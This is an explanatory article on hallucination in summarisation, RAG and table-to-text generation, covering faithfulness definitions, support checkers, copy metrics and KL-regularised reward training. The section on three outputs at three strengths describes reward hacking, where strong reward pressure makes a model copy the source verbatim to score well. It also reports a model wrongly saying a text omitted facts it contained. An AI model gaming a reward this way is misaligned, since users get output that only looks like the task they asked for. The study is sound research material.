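# Hallucination in text generated from a source, and how alignment strength changes it

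## Writing from a source: unsupported content, alignment strength and copying

Many everyday tasks for a language model require output that stays faithful to a source, such as a document or table. The model may summarise a report, translate a letter, put a row of figures into words, or answer a question from passages fetched by a search step, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). People who read the output have often not read the source, so they cannot tell when the model has added something the source does not support. Researchers call these additions hallucinations, and they are still common. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a summarisation leaderboard run by the company Vectara. In late October 2026, the latest releases from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent on that leaderboard. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025,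 had a lower rate than any of them, at 5.6 percent.

An invented example of each task:

| Task | Source | Faithful output | Output with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The council will close the harbour bridge on 3 May for nine weeks while crews replace its cables. | The harbour bridge closes on 3 May for nine weeks. | The harbour bridge closes on 3 May after an inspector found rust. |
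| Translation | Le train de Lyon arrive à huit heures. | The train from Lyon arrives at eight. | The hotel in Lyon serves breakfast until ten. |
| Table description | Station: Alder Hill. Date: 4 June. Rain: 12 mm. | Alder Hill had 12 mm of rain on 4 June. | Alder Hill had 12 mm of rain on 4 June, its wettest day this year. |
| Answer from passages | Question: When does the museum open on Sundays? Passage: The museum opens at ten from Tuesday to Saturday and at noon on Sundays. | At noon. | At noon, and entry is free. |

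Developers can train such additions away by rewarding faithful output. How strongly the reward influences the model then matters a good deal, because a model can easily be faithful by repeating the source word for word, which few people want when they ask for a summary.

### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of hallucination

Faithfulness is how well an output agrees with its source, and factuality is how well it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Conversely, a summary can be faithful but false if it accurately reports a mistaken article.

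Unsupported content is anything in the output that the source neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. In tasks with a source, a hallucination is output that contradicts the source or adds unsupported content. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides hallucinations by their logical relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article never mentions China. The rust in the bridge example is extrinsic, but the summary would have contained an intrinsic hallucination if it had put the closure at six weeks.

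The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are slightly older, and their meaning has shifted a little. Maynez and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic ones misuse terms and concepts from the document, and extrinsic ones add material that is not in it. Sorting claims by their logical relation to the source gives mostly the same result and is easier to write down. Let R ⊨ c mean that the reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c that R contradicts c. A claim is an intrinsic hallucination when R ⊨ ¬c, and an extrinsic one when neither R ⊨ c nor R ⊨ ¬c holds.

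*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to separate two labels that often share a name. Under the faithfulness label, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that R does not support. Under the factual-correctness label, it is hallucinated only if R contradicts a claim or a specific claim is untrue. The labels agree on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added, but only the faithfulness label counts true but unsupported facts as hallucinations. In a test on 900 question–answer pairs that people had labelled for factual correctness, most pairings of judging and answering model came closer to the human labels when the judge was prompted to assess correctness instead of faithfulness. The test used open-domain questions with short reference answers and no source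 to be faithful to. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and RAG.

Usage also varies by field. According to Ji and colleagues, most translation researchers reserve "hallucination" for output completely disconnected from the sentence it should translate, like the hotel breakfast above. Elsewhere, the word has come to mean any fluent false statement, whether or not the text was written from a source. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

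### How a support checker works, and how it errs

Reading every output against its source is impractical, so researchers use a support checker, a model that judges whether a source supports a sentence or a whole output. Given a document d and a claim c, the checker returns the probability that d supports c, which the user turns into a yes or no, usually at a threshold of 0.5. To score a summary, researchers check each sentence against the whole document and report the share that pass, as *PrefixNLI* (2025) does with MiniCheck, a popular checker. A stricter rule passes an output only if every sentence passes.

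Older metrics counted the words two texts shared. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, object that these metrics ignore synonyms and give a connective as much weight as a name. Other metrics generate questions from the output and compare the answers found in the output with those found in the source, so their results depend on the quality of the questions and of the model answering them. Most current checkers are based on entailment models, which classify whether one text follows from another. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) traces the first use of such models on summaries to Falke and colleagues in 2019, who found that the standard entailment training data transferred poorly to the task. Developers therefore trained later checkers on data closer to the task.

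A general-purpose language model can also be prompted to check for unsupported content. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the model the document and one sentence from a summary, and tells it to answer 1 only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in the sentence. Paraphrase is acceptable, and the model should answer 0 when in doubt. That last instruction is a policy decision, because a checker told to be conservative will fail more sentences that are actually supported.

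The usual test of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or not. In *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, its maintainers use "grounded factuality" to mean faithfulness, or support from a given document. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it flags, so guessing scores 50 percent. Hobbs and Hinson, who built one of the best systems, report that these systems scored about 79.5 percent in November 2026. Two commercial checkers that they ran individually each accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and flagged about 67 percent of unsupported ones.

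Those error rates distort any hallucination rate measured with such a checker. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are unsupported. The checker catches about 7 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the 90 supported ones, so it reports a rate near 17 percent. If 50 of the 100 are unsupported, it reports 39 percent. With these error rates, the estimate is too high when the true rate is below 25 percent and too low when it is above. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, examined five checkers on the LLM-AggreFact data and found that the same checker could overestimate a system's error rate on one dataset and underestimate it on another. Checkers with similar scores also disagreed about which claims were unsupported. The two best checkers had balanced accuracies of 77.4 and 76.2 percent, but on 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of them were flagged by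 both.

The checkers' errors also depend on how closely a claim's wording matches the document, which is more troubling for training. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their two-word sequences also occur in the document. When the overlap was high, checkers tended to miss unsupported claims, catching only about half in summarisation and long-form question answering. A copied sentence with one wrong number can therefore get through. When the overlap was low, they rejected too many supported claims, which penalises heavy paraphrase. Checkers with a short input limit also split the document into chunks and accept a claim if any single chunk supports it, so they may reject a sentence that correctly joins a fact from page 1 with a fact from page 9.

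A high faithfulness score also does not show that an output is useful. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question scores 100 percent for faithfulness. It shows ChatGPT-5-mini moving toward this behavior when prompted not to make things up, often replying that the text did not mention facts that were there. A checker also compares the output only with the document it receives, so it passes errors that the output faithfully repeats from that document. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) states this limit for its own checker.

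### Measuring how much an output copies

Extractive output reuses the source's sentences, and abstractive output rephrases them. Most real summaries fall between, and Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised two numbers to place them. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also occurs in the source. If it finds one, it marks the run as a copied fragment and jumps past it; otherwise it moves on by one word. With m for the number of words in the summary and ℓ for the length of each fragment:

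coverage = (1/m) × Σ ℓ

density = (1/m) × Σ ℓ²

A ten-word summary of the bridge notice might read, "Repairs close the harbour bridge to traffic for nine weeks." It copies the fragments "close the harbour bridge" (four words) and "for nine weeks" (three words) from the source. "Repairs", "to" and "traffic" do not occur in the source. Coverage is (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7 and density is (4² + 3²)/10 = 2.5.

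Coverage is the share of words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment to which each word belongs, counting uncopied words as zero, so it rises steeply with long quotations. A ten-word text copied in one piece has coverage 1 and density 10. Shuffling its words so that no two neighbours stay together leaves coverage at 1 but lowers density to 1. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formulas to answers drawn from passages, under the names copy coverage and copy density.

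Neither coverage nor density measures faithfulness. "The bridge will close the council" contradicts the notice, but every word in it comes from the notice, so it has a coverage of 1 and a density of 2. Single shared words also inflate coverage, since almost any English sentence shares a "the" with its source. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, avoid this inflation by counting only verbatim matches above a minimum length.

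### Training on a reward, with a charge for moving away

Reward training scores a model's outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from people's preferences, a model trained to predict those preferences, or a support checker. Pham and colleagues study the simplest checker-based reward, which is the share of an answer's sentences that pass the check.

Left to itself, this process can wreck a model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists what over-optimised models produce: repeated text, sudden changes of language, masses of special characters. The usual protection is to keep a copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model, and to charge the trained model for moving away from it. The most popular such charge as of 2026, Lambert writes, is the KL penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment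 of Language Models*, who also show how to change the strength without retraining, set out the standard objective. In slightly simpler notation, training looks for the model p that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × E[ KL( p(·|x) ‖ p₀(·|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, including the source, and y is an output. The reward r(x, y) is a single number, p(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives y, and p₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model. E stands for an average: over prompts in both terms, and in the reward term also over outputs that the trained model writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved:

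KL( p ‖ p₀ ) = Σ p(y|x) × log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ), summed over all outputs y

The divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows large when the trained model puts much probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Alignment strength, meaning how strongly the reward pulls the model away from its reference, therefore rises as β falls.

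The best possible p has an exact formula, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(p/p₀) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), that average equals the average of log( p / (p₀ exp(r/β)) ). Now divide p₀ exp(r/β) by its sum over all outputs, Z(x), so that it becomes a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between p and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), on which the choice of p has no effect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is

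p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every possible text. Training only approximates the optimum, but the formula still shows the distribution that training moves toward.

### Three outputs at three strengths

Suppose the model can write only three summaries of a document: a fluent one with an invented addition, a faithful rewrite, and a verbatim copy of sentences from the document. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, respectively. A support checker gives the summary with the invented addition a reward of 0, the rewrite 0.9 and the copy 1.0.

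At β = 0.1 the factors exp(r/β) are 1, about 8,103 and about 22,026. Multiplied by the reference probabilities they come to 0.6, 3,160 and 220, and dividing by the total of 3,381 gives roughly 0, 93 and 7 percent. The same sum at other strengths gives this table:

| Setting | Invented addition | Faithful rewrite | Verbatim copy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.36 |
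| β = 0.5 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0.72 |
| β = 0.1 | 0% | 93% | 7% | 0.91 |
| β = 0.02 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 0.98 |

As β falls to 0.1, rewrites replace invented content, which is presumably what the reward's designer wanted. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.02, no invented content is left to remove, and the average reward keeps rising only because copies replace rewrites. Switching from rewrites to copies raises the average reward by about 0.07 and the KL divergence by about 2.4. The penalty for the extra divergence is 0.24 at β = 0.1 and 0.05 at β = 0.02, so the gain in reward outweighs it only at the lower β.

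For any two outputs a and b, Z(x) cancels and leaves

p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

Only the difference in reward matters, and dividing it by β magnifies it when β is small. The rewrite starts out 39 times as likely as the copy. If the copy's reward is 0.1 higher, the copy becomes more likely than the rewrite once exp(0.1/β) exceeds 39, which happens when β drops below about 0.027. If its reward is only 0.01 higher, β has to drop below about 0.0027.

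If the rewrite and the copy earn equal reward, the exponential factor is 1 at every β, so the rewrite stays 39 times as likely as the copy. At extreme strength, their probabilities settle at 97.5 and 2.5 percent. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which examines why reward training makes outputs less varied. At the optimum, high strength therefore makes the copy more likely than the rewrite only if the copy earns at least slightly more reward.

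There is good reason to expect that it will. Pham and colleagues report that human annotators of RAGTruth, a dataset of hallucinations in RAG, labeled 12.2 percent of the sentences that models wrote themselves as unsupported, compared with 1.9 percent of copied sentences. Even a faultless checker would give an average score of about 0.88 to a written sentence and 0.98 to a copied one, almost the same gap as in the example. A real checker also scores supported paraphrases lower than copied text, which widens the gap.

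Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The bottom row of the table is an example if the user wanted a short restatement in new words, because the model scored well without writing one, but not if the user was a lawyer who wanted the exact clause. Copying is also harder to spot than the garbled text on Lambert's list, because a copied sentence is usually fluent and nearly always faithful.

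Sampling pressure steers a model's output during generation, without retraining the model. Methods include lowering the temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely next words, reweighting word probabilities towards what the source suggests, and drawing several outputs and keeping the one that a checker scores highest. This last method can also lead to copying. In the example, a hundred draws from the reference model include at least one verbatim copy about 63 percent of the time, and a selector using the same rewards will pick the copy.

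## News summaries: what counts as hallucination when the reference adds facts

A model trained to imitate human-written summaries also learns to add the kinds of things their writers added. In XSum, a widely used dataset of BBC news, about three in four of the human-written summaries contain something their source does not support. Most of these additions are probably true, since a journalist who knew the story wrote them. Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as hallucinations, and anyone who designs a reward for faithfulness has to decide whether they do.

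### First sentences as summaries

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, wanted a summarisation task that a system could not do well by copying sentences. Many BBC articles open with a single sentence on what the story is about, usually written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 such articles from 2010 to 2017, used the opening sentence of each as the reference summary, and kept the rest as the source. The sources average 431 words and the summaries 23.

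The design made copying a poor strategy. About 36 percent of the words in XSum's reference summaries are missing from the source, compared with 17 percent in similar datasets built from CNN and the Daily Mail. Some of the new words only rephrase the article, but others add facts. The journalist wrote the opening sentence as part of the article and had no reason to repeat all its facts later. After the cut, one article begins, "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach in Caparica". The removed sentence had described the incident, a light aircraft's emergency landing. Removing the first sentence of another article, on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, also removed the year of the election, 2016.

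### How many of the additions are true

Maynez and colleagues measured the effect in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and, for each one, took the BBC's own summary sentence and the outputs of four systems trained on XSum. PtGen is a recurrent network that can copy words from the source, and TConvS2S is the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues built for XSum. TranS2S is a Transformer trained from scratch, and BertS2S is a Transformer that starts from the weights of BERT, a model pretrained on a large body of text.

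Maynez and colleagues trained three annotators in two pilot rounds. The annotators then read each of the 2,500 summaries beside its article and marked every unsupported stretch of words as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. In a second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the hallucinated summaries from the four systems were true. The percentages below are shares of all 500 summaries from each writer.

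| Summaries by | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalists | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | not checked |

The systems added outside material slightly less often than the journalists did, as one would expect if they had learned to do so from the references. They misused material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, and the references explain much less of that. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90 percent of the systems' additions (extrinsic hallucinations) were wrong.

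That figure depends on a strict way of counting. A hallucinated summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged the whole summary true, so one wrong name made it count as false, however many correct facts it added. A fifth system, which Maynez and colleagues left out of the human study because of its poor automatic scores, wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid" in the 2016 election. It supplied the right year, but no such MP exists.

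Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, counted single names, places, dates and numbers instead. They labelled 2,838 of these in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a newer pretrained model. Leaving aside the few that misused something in the article, 862 were not supported by it. Of these, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm online. The share of additions that were true rises from under 10 percent to 51 percent, partly because BART was a better model and partly because a correct year now counts as true even when the name beside it is wrong.

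References that add facts also distort the automatic scores. For each article, Maynez and colleagues picked the summary from four systems that an entailment model rated as best supported. This raised the share of fully faithful summaries to 31.5 percent, from 26.9 percent for the best single system, but the score for word overlap with the BBC sentence fell from 38.4 to 35.9. A system loses overlap points when it leaves out the journalist's extra facts. Maynez and colleagues also warned that a system could easily game the entailment score by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails.

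Unsupported content has causes other than bad references. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, prompted four small language models to summarise XSum articles and had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful passages. GPT-4o found such passages in 70 percent of the summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 25 percent of those by an 8-billion-parameter one. Neither model had to imitate the BBC sentences for this task. GPT-4o's judgements are not comparable with those of three trained people, but the gap between the two Llama models suggests that ability matters as well as training data.

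### The case for each side

The strict view counts every unsupported addition as a hallucination, even if it is true. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithful summaries this way, and the prompts for recent support checkers often follow the same rule. The prompt in *Bi'an* (2025) fails any answer that includes information beyond the document. The one in *FaithLens* (2025) passes a claim only if the document supports every part of it.

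The best argument for strictness is that readers cannot tell a true addition from a false one. The excluded system's "2016" was right. Another XSum system wrongly added "2007" to a summary of an article about Ban Ki-moon's priorities, and *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) uses that summary as its example of an error. Both sentences are fluent, and nothing in the wording shows which year is wrong. About half of the names and dates that BART added were wrong.

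Many of the true additions probably came from other BBC articles in the training set. That also gives little reassurance, because it means the model was repeating what used to be true in similar stories. Cao and colleagues compared a model trained on XSum with one trained on the CNN and Daily Mail data, and found that many of the true additions were likely under the first model and very unlikely under the second.

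The tolerant view accepts additions that are true and useful. In Cao and colleagues' main example, an article on asylum policy refers only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Someone who has not read the article needs to know who is speaking, and a human editor would readily add the title. Under the strict rule, this summary scores the same as one that invents an MP. Maynez and colleagues found many errors, but they also favoured accepting additions that improve a summary and agree with background knowledge. Cao and colleagues later trained a summariser with a penalty only for untrue additions, which made more of its names and dates true without making it noticeably more extractive.

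The tolerant view is weakest in calling additions "useful", because both groups of annotators judged whether additions were true but not whether they helped a reader. A summary padded with correct but irrelevant facts would have done well on either measure.

### Background knowledge, inference and facts that change

Background knowledge is a problem for the strict view because readers need some of it just to understand the source. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament, whose winner receives a green jacket. A golf fan would find the six wins in the article itself, but other readers would think the summary had added them. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation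 Models* (2021) formally defines support and avoids this problem by assuming a "generic speaker", but acknowledges that any practical use of the definition must relax that assumption. Under the tolerant view, the summary is acceptable because Nicklaus did win the Masters six times.

Both views allow a summary to state what follows from its source, but they can differ on what follows. Maynez and colleagues describe a journalist who writes "President Obama" above an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, which they class as an intrinsic hallucination. TranS2S wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" for the Goldsmith article, which mentions the mayor of London and Goldsmith's likely rival Sadiq Khan. The step from source to summary is much the same in both cases, and only knowledge of the world shows that the first is right and the second wrong.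 An annotator who accepts the first because it is obvious is therefore no longer checking against the source.

Summaries of conversations produce milder cases, where the summary adds details that the speakers left out because both already knew them. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) calls this circumstantial inference. If one friend asks another to feed the cat until Sunday, a summary might say that the first friend is going away. Neither friend said so, but few readers would object. Whether the strict view counts this as hallucination depends on how much evidence is required, and careful people can disagree about that.

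Facts that change are the hardest case for the tolerant view. XSum's articles end in 2017, and Juncker left office in 2019. A model that learned his title from them could add it to a summary of a 2021 article about him, where it would be wrong. An addition can also become true later. The Goldsmith article names Boris Johnson as the current mayor, and Khan won the office in May 2016. A summary calling Khan the mayor of London would have been false when the article appeared, but an annotator with a search engine could have confirmed it a year later. Under the strict view, the verdict would be the same in any year because the source does not change.

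The tolerant view can therefore be applied consistently only if truth is judged as of a set date. Liu and colleagues, in their unified definition of hallucination, recommend a "versioned" reference for questions about the world, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. For a news summary, a snapshot from the day of publication seems the natural choice, although someone reading the summary ten years later may well want the current office-holder. The strict view has a similar problem, since a perfectly faithful summary written today would still present Johnson as the mayor.

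The strict label seems the better starting point for training and measurement, because it doesn't depend on the year or on what an annotator can find online. But it doesn't separate true additions from false ones. Readers care about that difference, and researchers have tried to record it separately in recent datasets.

### Grades in place of a yes or no

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected ten language models' summaries of 66 passages and had experts grade each suspect stretch of text. A "benign" hallucination is clearly absent from the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. A "questionable" one is text that some people would call a hallucination and others would not. Each summary receives the worst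 grade given to any part of it.

Which model looks best depends on which grades count as hallucination. The table gives the percentage of each model's summaries counted as hallucinated, with the model's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 (1st) | 52.5 (1st) | 65.6 (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3 (2nd) | 54.1 (2nd) | 62.3 (1st) |
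| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 (4th) | 62.3 (5th) | 83.6 (7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place to joint seventh when benign additions count as hallucinations, since about a fifth of its summaries contained such additions but nothing worse. The hallucination rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues chose passages where automatic checkers disagreed about most of the summaries.

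The experts did not agree very well on the grades. Bao and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.748 for telling supported summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.679 when benign additions counted as acceptable, and to 0.58 when questionable cases were a third category. The experts reached these figures only after a second round, in which they discussed their differences. When they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

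Ding and colleagues blame the definitions. All of FaithBench's annotators accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage said only that it was the prize's 46th year. To replace "benign", which depends on what a reader would welcome, Ding and colleagues propose a class called Out-Dependent. With D for the document, E for outside knowledge and s for a sentence of the summary, s is Out-Dependent when

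D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s

A sentence gets this label when the document alone does not imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do. An annotator who chooses the label has to cite a reliable web page, and the dataset keeps a copy of that page. The class includes Nicklaus's six Masters titles and the date of the Booker shortlist. It does not include a claim that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record with two holes-in-one. The record in the article was five holes-in-one by all players in one day, so Ding and colleagues label the claim as fabricated, whereas FaithBench's annotators had disagreed about it.

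Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences this way, including some from new summaries by GPT-5. About 9 percent of all sentences were Out-Dependent. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6 percent were fabricated or contradicted the document, and another 16 percent were Out-Dependent or, rarely, ambiguous. A strict count could give GPT-5 an error rate of up to 22 percent, nearly four times the rate under a tolerant count. Language models used as checkers mostly passed Out-Dependent sentences as supported, even though their prompt defined the class. Ding and colleagues suspect that the checkers draw on their own knowledge without recognising it. A developer who uses such a model to reward strict faithfulness may end up rewarding something closer to the tolerant view.

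Human labels can also depart from the stated rule. *Averaging Bias* tested whether people who give one label to a whole summary fail it for a single unsupported sentence. Across four benchmarks, between 2 and 40 percent of the summaries that people had passed contained a sentence that all five judging models flagged. An annotator then checked 78 of those sentences against their documents and found 61 unsupported. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right, so some of their apparent tolerance for added facts may be due to fatigue.

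Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead define a hallucination as an incorrect statement that a model makes without expressing any doubt. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35 percent defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

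Kim and colleagues then split confident errors by whether rewording the question ever produces the right answer. Their experiments use trivia questions with no source, so the results do not carry over directly to summaries. Their definition also does not settle the older dispute, because "incorrect" can mean incorrect according to the source or according to the facts of the world. But it does suggest a way to add background without misleading readers. A summary of the Goldsmith article could say that the election is probably the one in 2016, though the article gives no year. The year would still be unsupported content, but readers would know to check it.

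## Text from tables: gaps in the data and a setting for faithfulness

Data-to-text generation turns tables, database records and other structured data into prose such as weather forecasts, match reports and phone descriptions. A table is short and tidy, so a wrong value is easier to spot than an error in a news summary. Statements that depend on several values are harder to check. In some of the main training datasets, as in XSum, the human-written texts contain facts that the source lacks.

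### Four sentences about one table

Suppose the weather station at Alder Hill has these records for one spring:

| Month | Rain (mm) |
|---|---|
| March | 40 |
| April | 55 |
| May | 70 |

| Sentence | Relation to the table | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Hill had 55 mm of rain in April. | One cell states it | No |
| Alder Hill had 65 mm of rain in April. | One cell contradicts it | Yes, intrinsic |
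| Rainfall rose every month and came to 165 mm in all. | Three cells together imply it | No |
| The May rain flooded the village road. | No cell bears on it | Yes, extrinsic |

The total in the third sentence does not appear in the table, but it is correct, since 40 + 55 + 70 = 165. A total of 175 mm would look just as plausible, and a reader could catch the error only by adding up the column. A checker that looks for matching numbers would reject both totals, so it cannot tell which is correct. Rankings and trends are hard cases too. To call May the wettest month, a model has to compare every row, and to describe a trend it also has to take the rows in the right order.

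In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) gives an example where the only data is a temperature above 22 °C. "Above 21" follows, "above 23" and "below 25" are extrinsic hallucinations, and "below 22" is an intrinsic one. Whether "It's a warm day" follows depends on what counts as warm. Van Deemter also leaves open whether a statement is a hallucination if the data only make it very probable.

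### Texts that go beyond their tables

WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, pairs the fact box in each article with the article's opening sentence. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether the boxes supported the sentences. By majority vote, 62 percent of the sentences contained information that the boxes didn't support. Agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the workers sometimes differed over what one can reasonably infer from a table.

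One fact box gives Michael Dahlquist's birth and death dates, birthplace (Seattle) and occupation (drummer). The human-written sentence adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. Training pushes a model to give each word of that sentence a high probability. Nothing in the box indicates the name "Silkworm", so the model can learn little from that word except that band names tend to follow such phrases. When it later describes another drummer, it may well name a band that isn't in the box.

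The usual scores reward this habit. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with the human-written text. Dhingra and colleagues wrote a description that falsely puts Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead, and it got a BLEU score of 0.79, while a correct description calling him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, got 0.73. Their own metric, PARENT, also compares the output with the table, and it scored the correct description higher, at 0.84 to 0.76.

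Longer texts leave more room for additions. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, built RotoWire from about 4,900 professional reports on NBA basketball games and the statistics for each game. The reports average 337 words. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that only about 60 percent of their content could be matched to the tables. Wang sorted the unmatched statements in 30 reports:

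| Unmatched statements about | Share |
|---|---|
| Earlier games, averages and career records | 43.9% |
| The team's schedule | 21.0% |
| Moments within the game, such as a late winning shot | 14.7% |
| Judgements, such as that one player carried the team | 14.7% |
| Combined figures for several players | 5.7% |

The last row is the same kind of case as the 165 mm of rain. The combined score of two players follows from the table, so Wang's count of unmatched content is somewhat higher than a count of unsupported content would be.

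One system wrote that Houston came back from eight points down at half-time to win "on the road", although the table listed Houston as the home team. Wang removed content that had no match in the tables from the training reports and retrained three existing systems on the rest. Among the figures extracted from the systems' output, the share that agreed with the table rose by 2.7 percentage points on average. This measure covers only statements that a program can match to a type of table entry, which excludes invented injuries and fixtures, so the full benefit may have been larger.

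For *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected Wikipedia sentences that overlapped with a table and had annotators clean them. The annotators highlighted the cells that supported each sentence, deleted every unsupported phrase, replaced unclear pronouns with names and corrected the grammar. The deletions cut the average sentence from 26.6 words to 15.9. Annotators kept anything that followed logically from the table. In a sample of 100 sentences, 21 required reasoning and 13 required a comparison between cells. The dataset has over 120,000 training examples, and the model receives the highlighted cells as a guide to what to describe.

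Cleaner texts didn't make the models reliable. Human judges found 93.6 percent of ToTTo's own sentences faithful, but only 76.2 and 73.6 percent of the sentences from the two best models. One model wrote that the 1956 motorcycle season had eight grands prix, though it could have counted six. Another sentence reported a 17–6 defeat for the rugby team Western Province as a win.

A model can imitate ToTTo's sentences more closely and yet be less faithful to the tables. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. An entailment model scored how well the table supported each description. With no examples in the prompt, LLaDA had a BLEU score of 11.3 and an entailment score of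 0.78. Five examples raised BLEU to 22.0 and lowered entailment to 0.52. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ToTTo pairs, its best BLEU score was 24.2, with entailment at 0.36. In a human check of 30 outputs per model, 47 percent were faithful before fine-tuning and 27 percent after, and the fine-tuned model often swapped one name for another. The sample is small and covers only one model, but the results agree with the entailment scores.

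### Filippova's label

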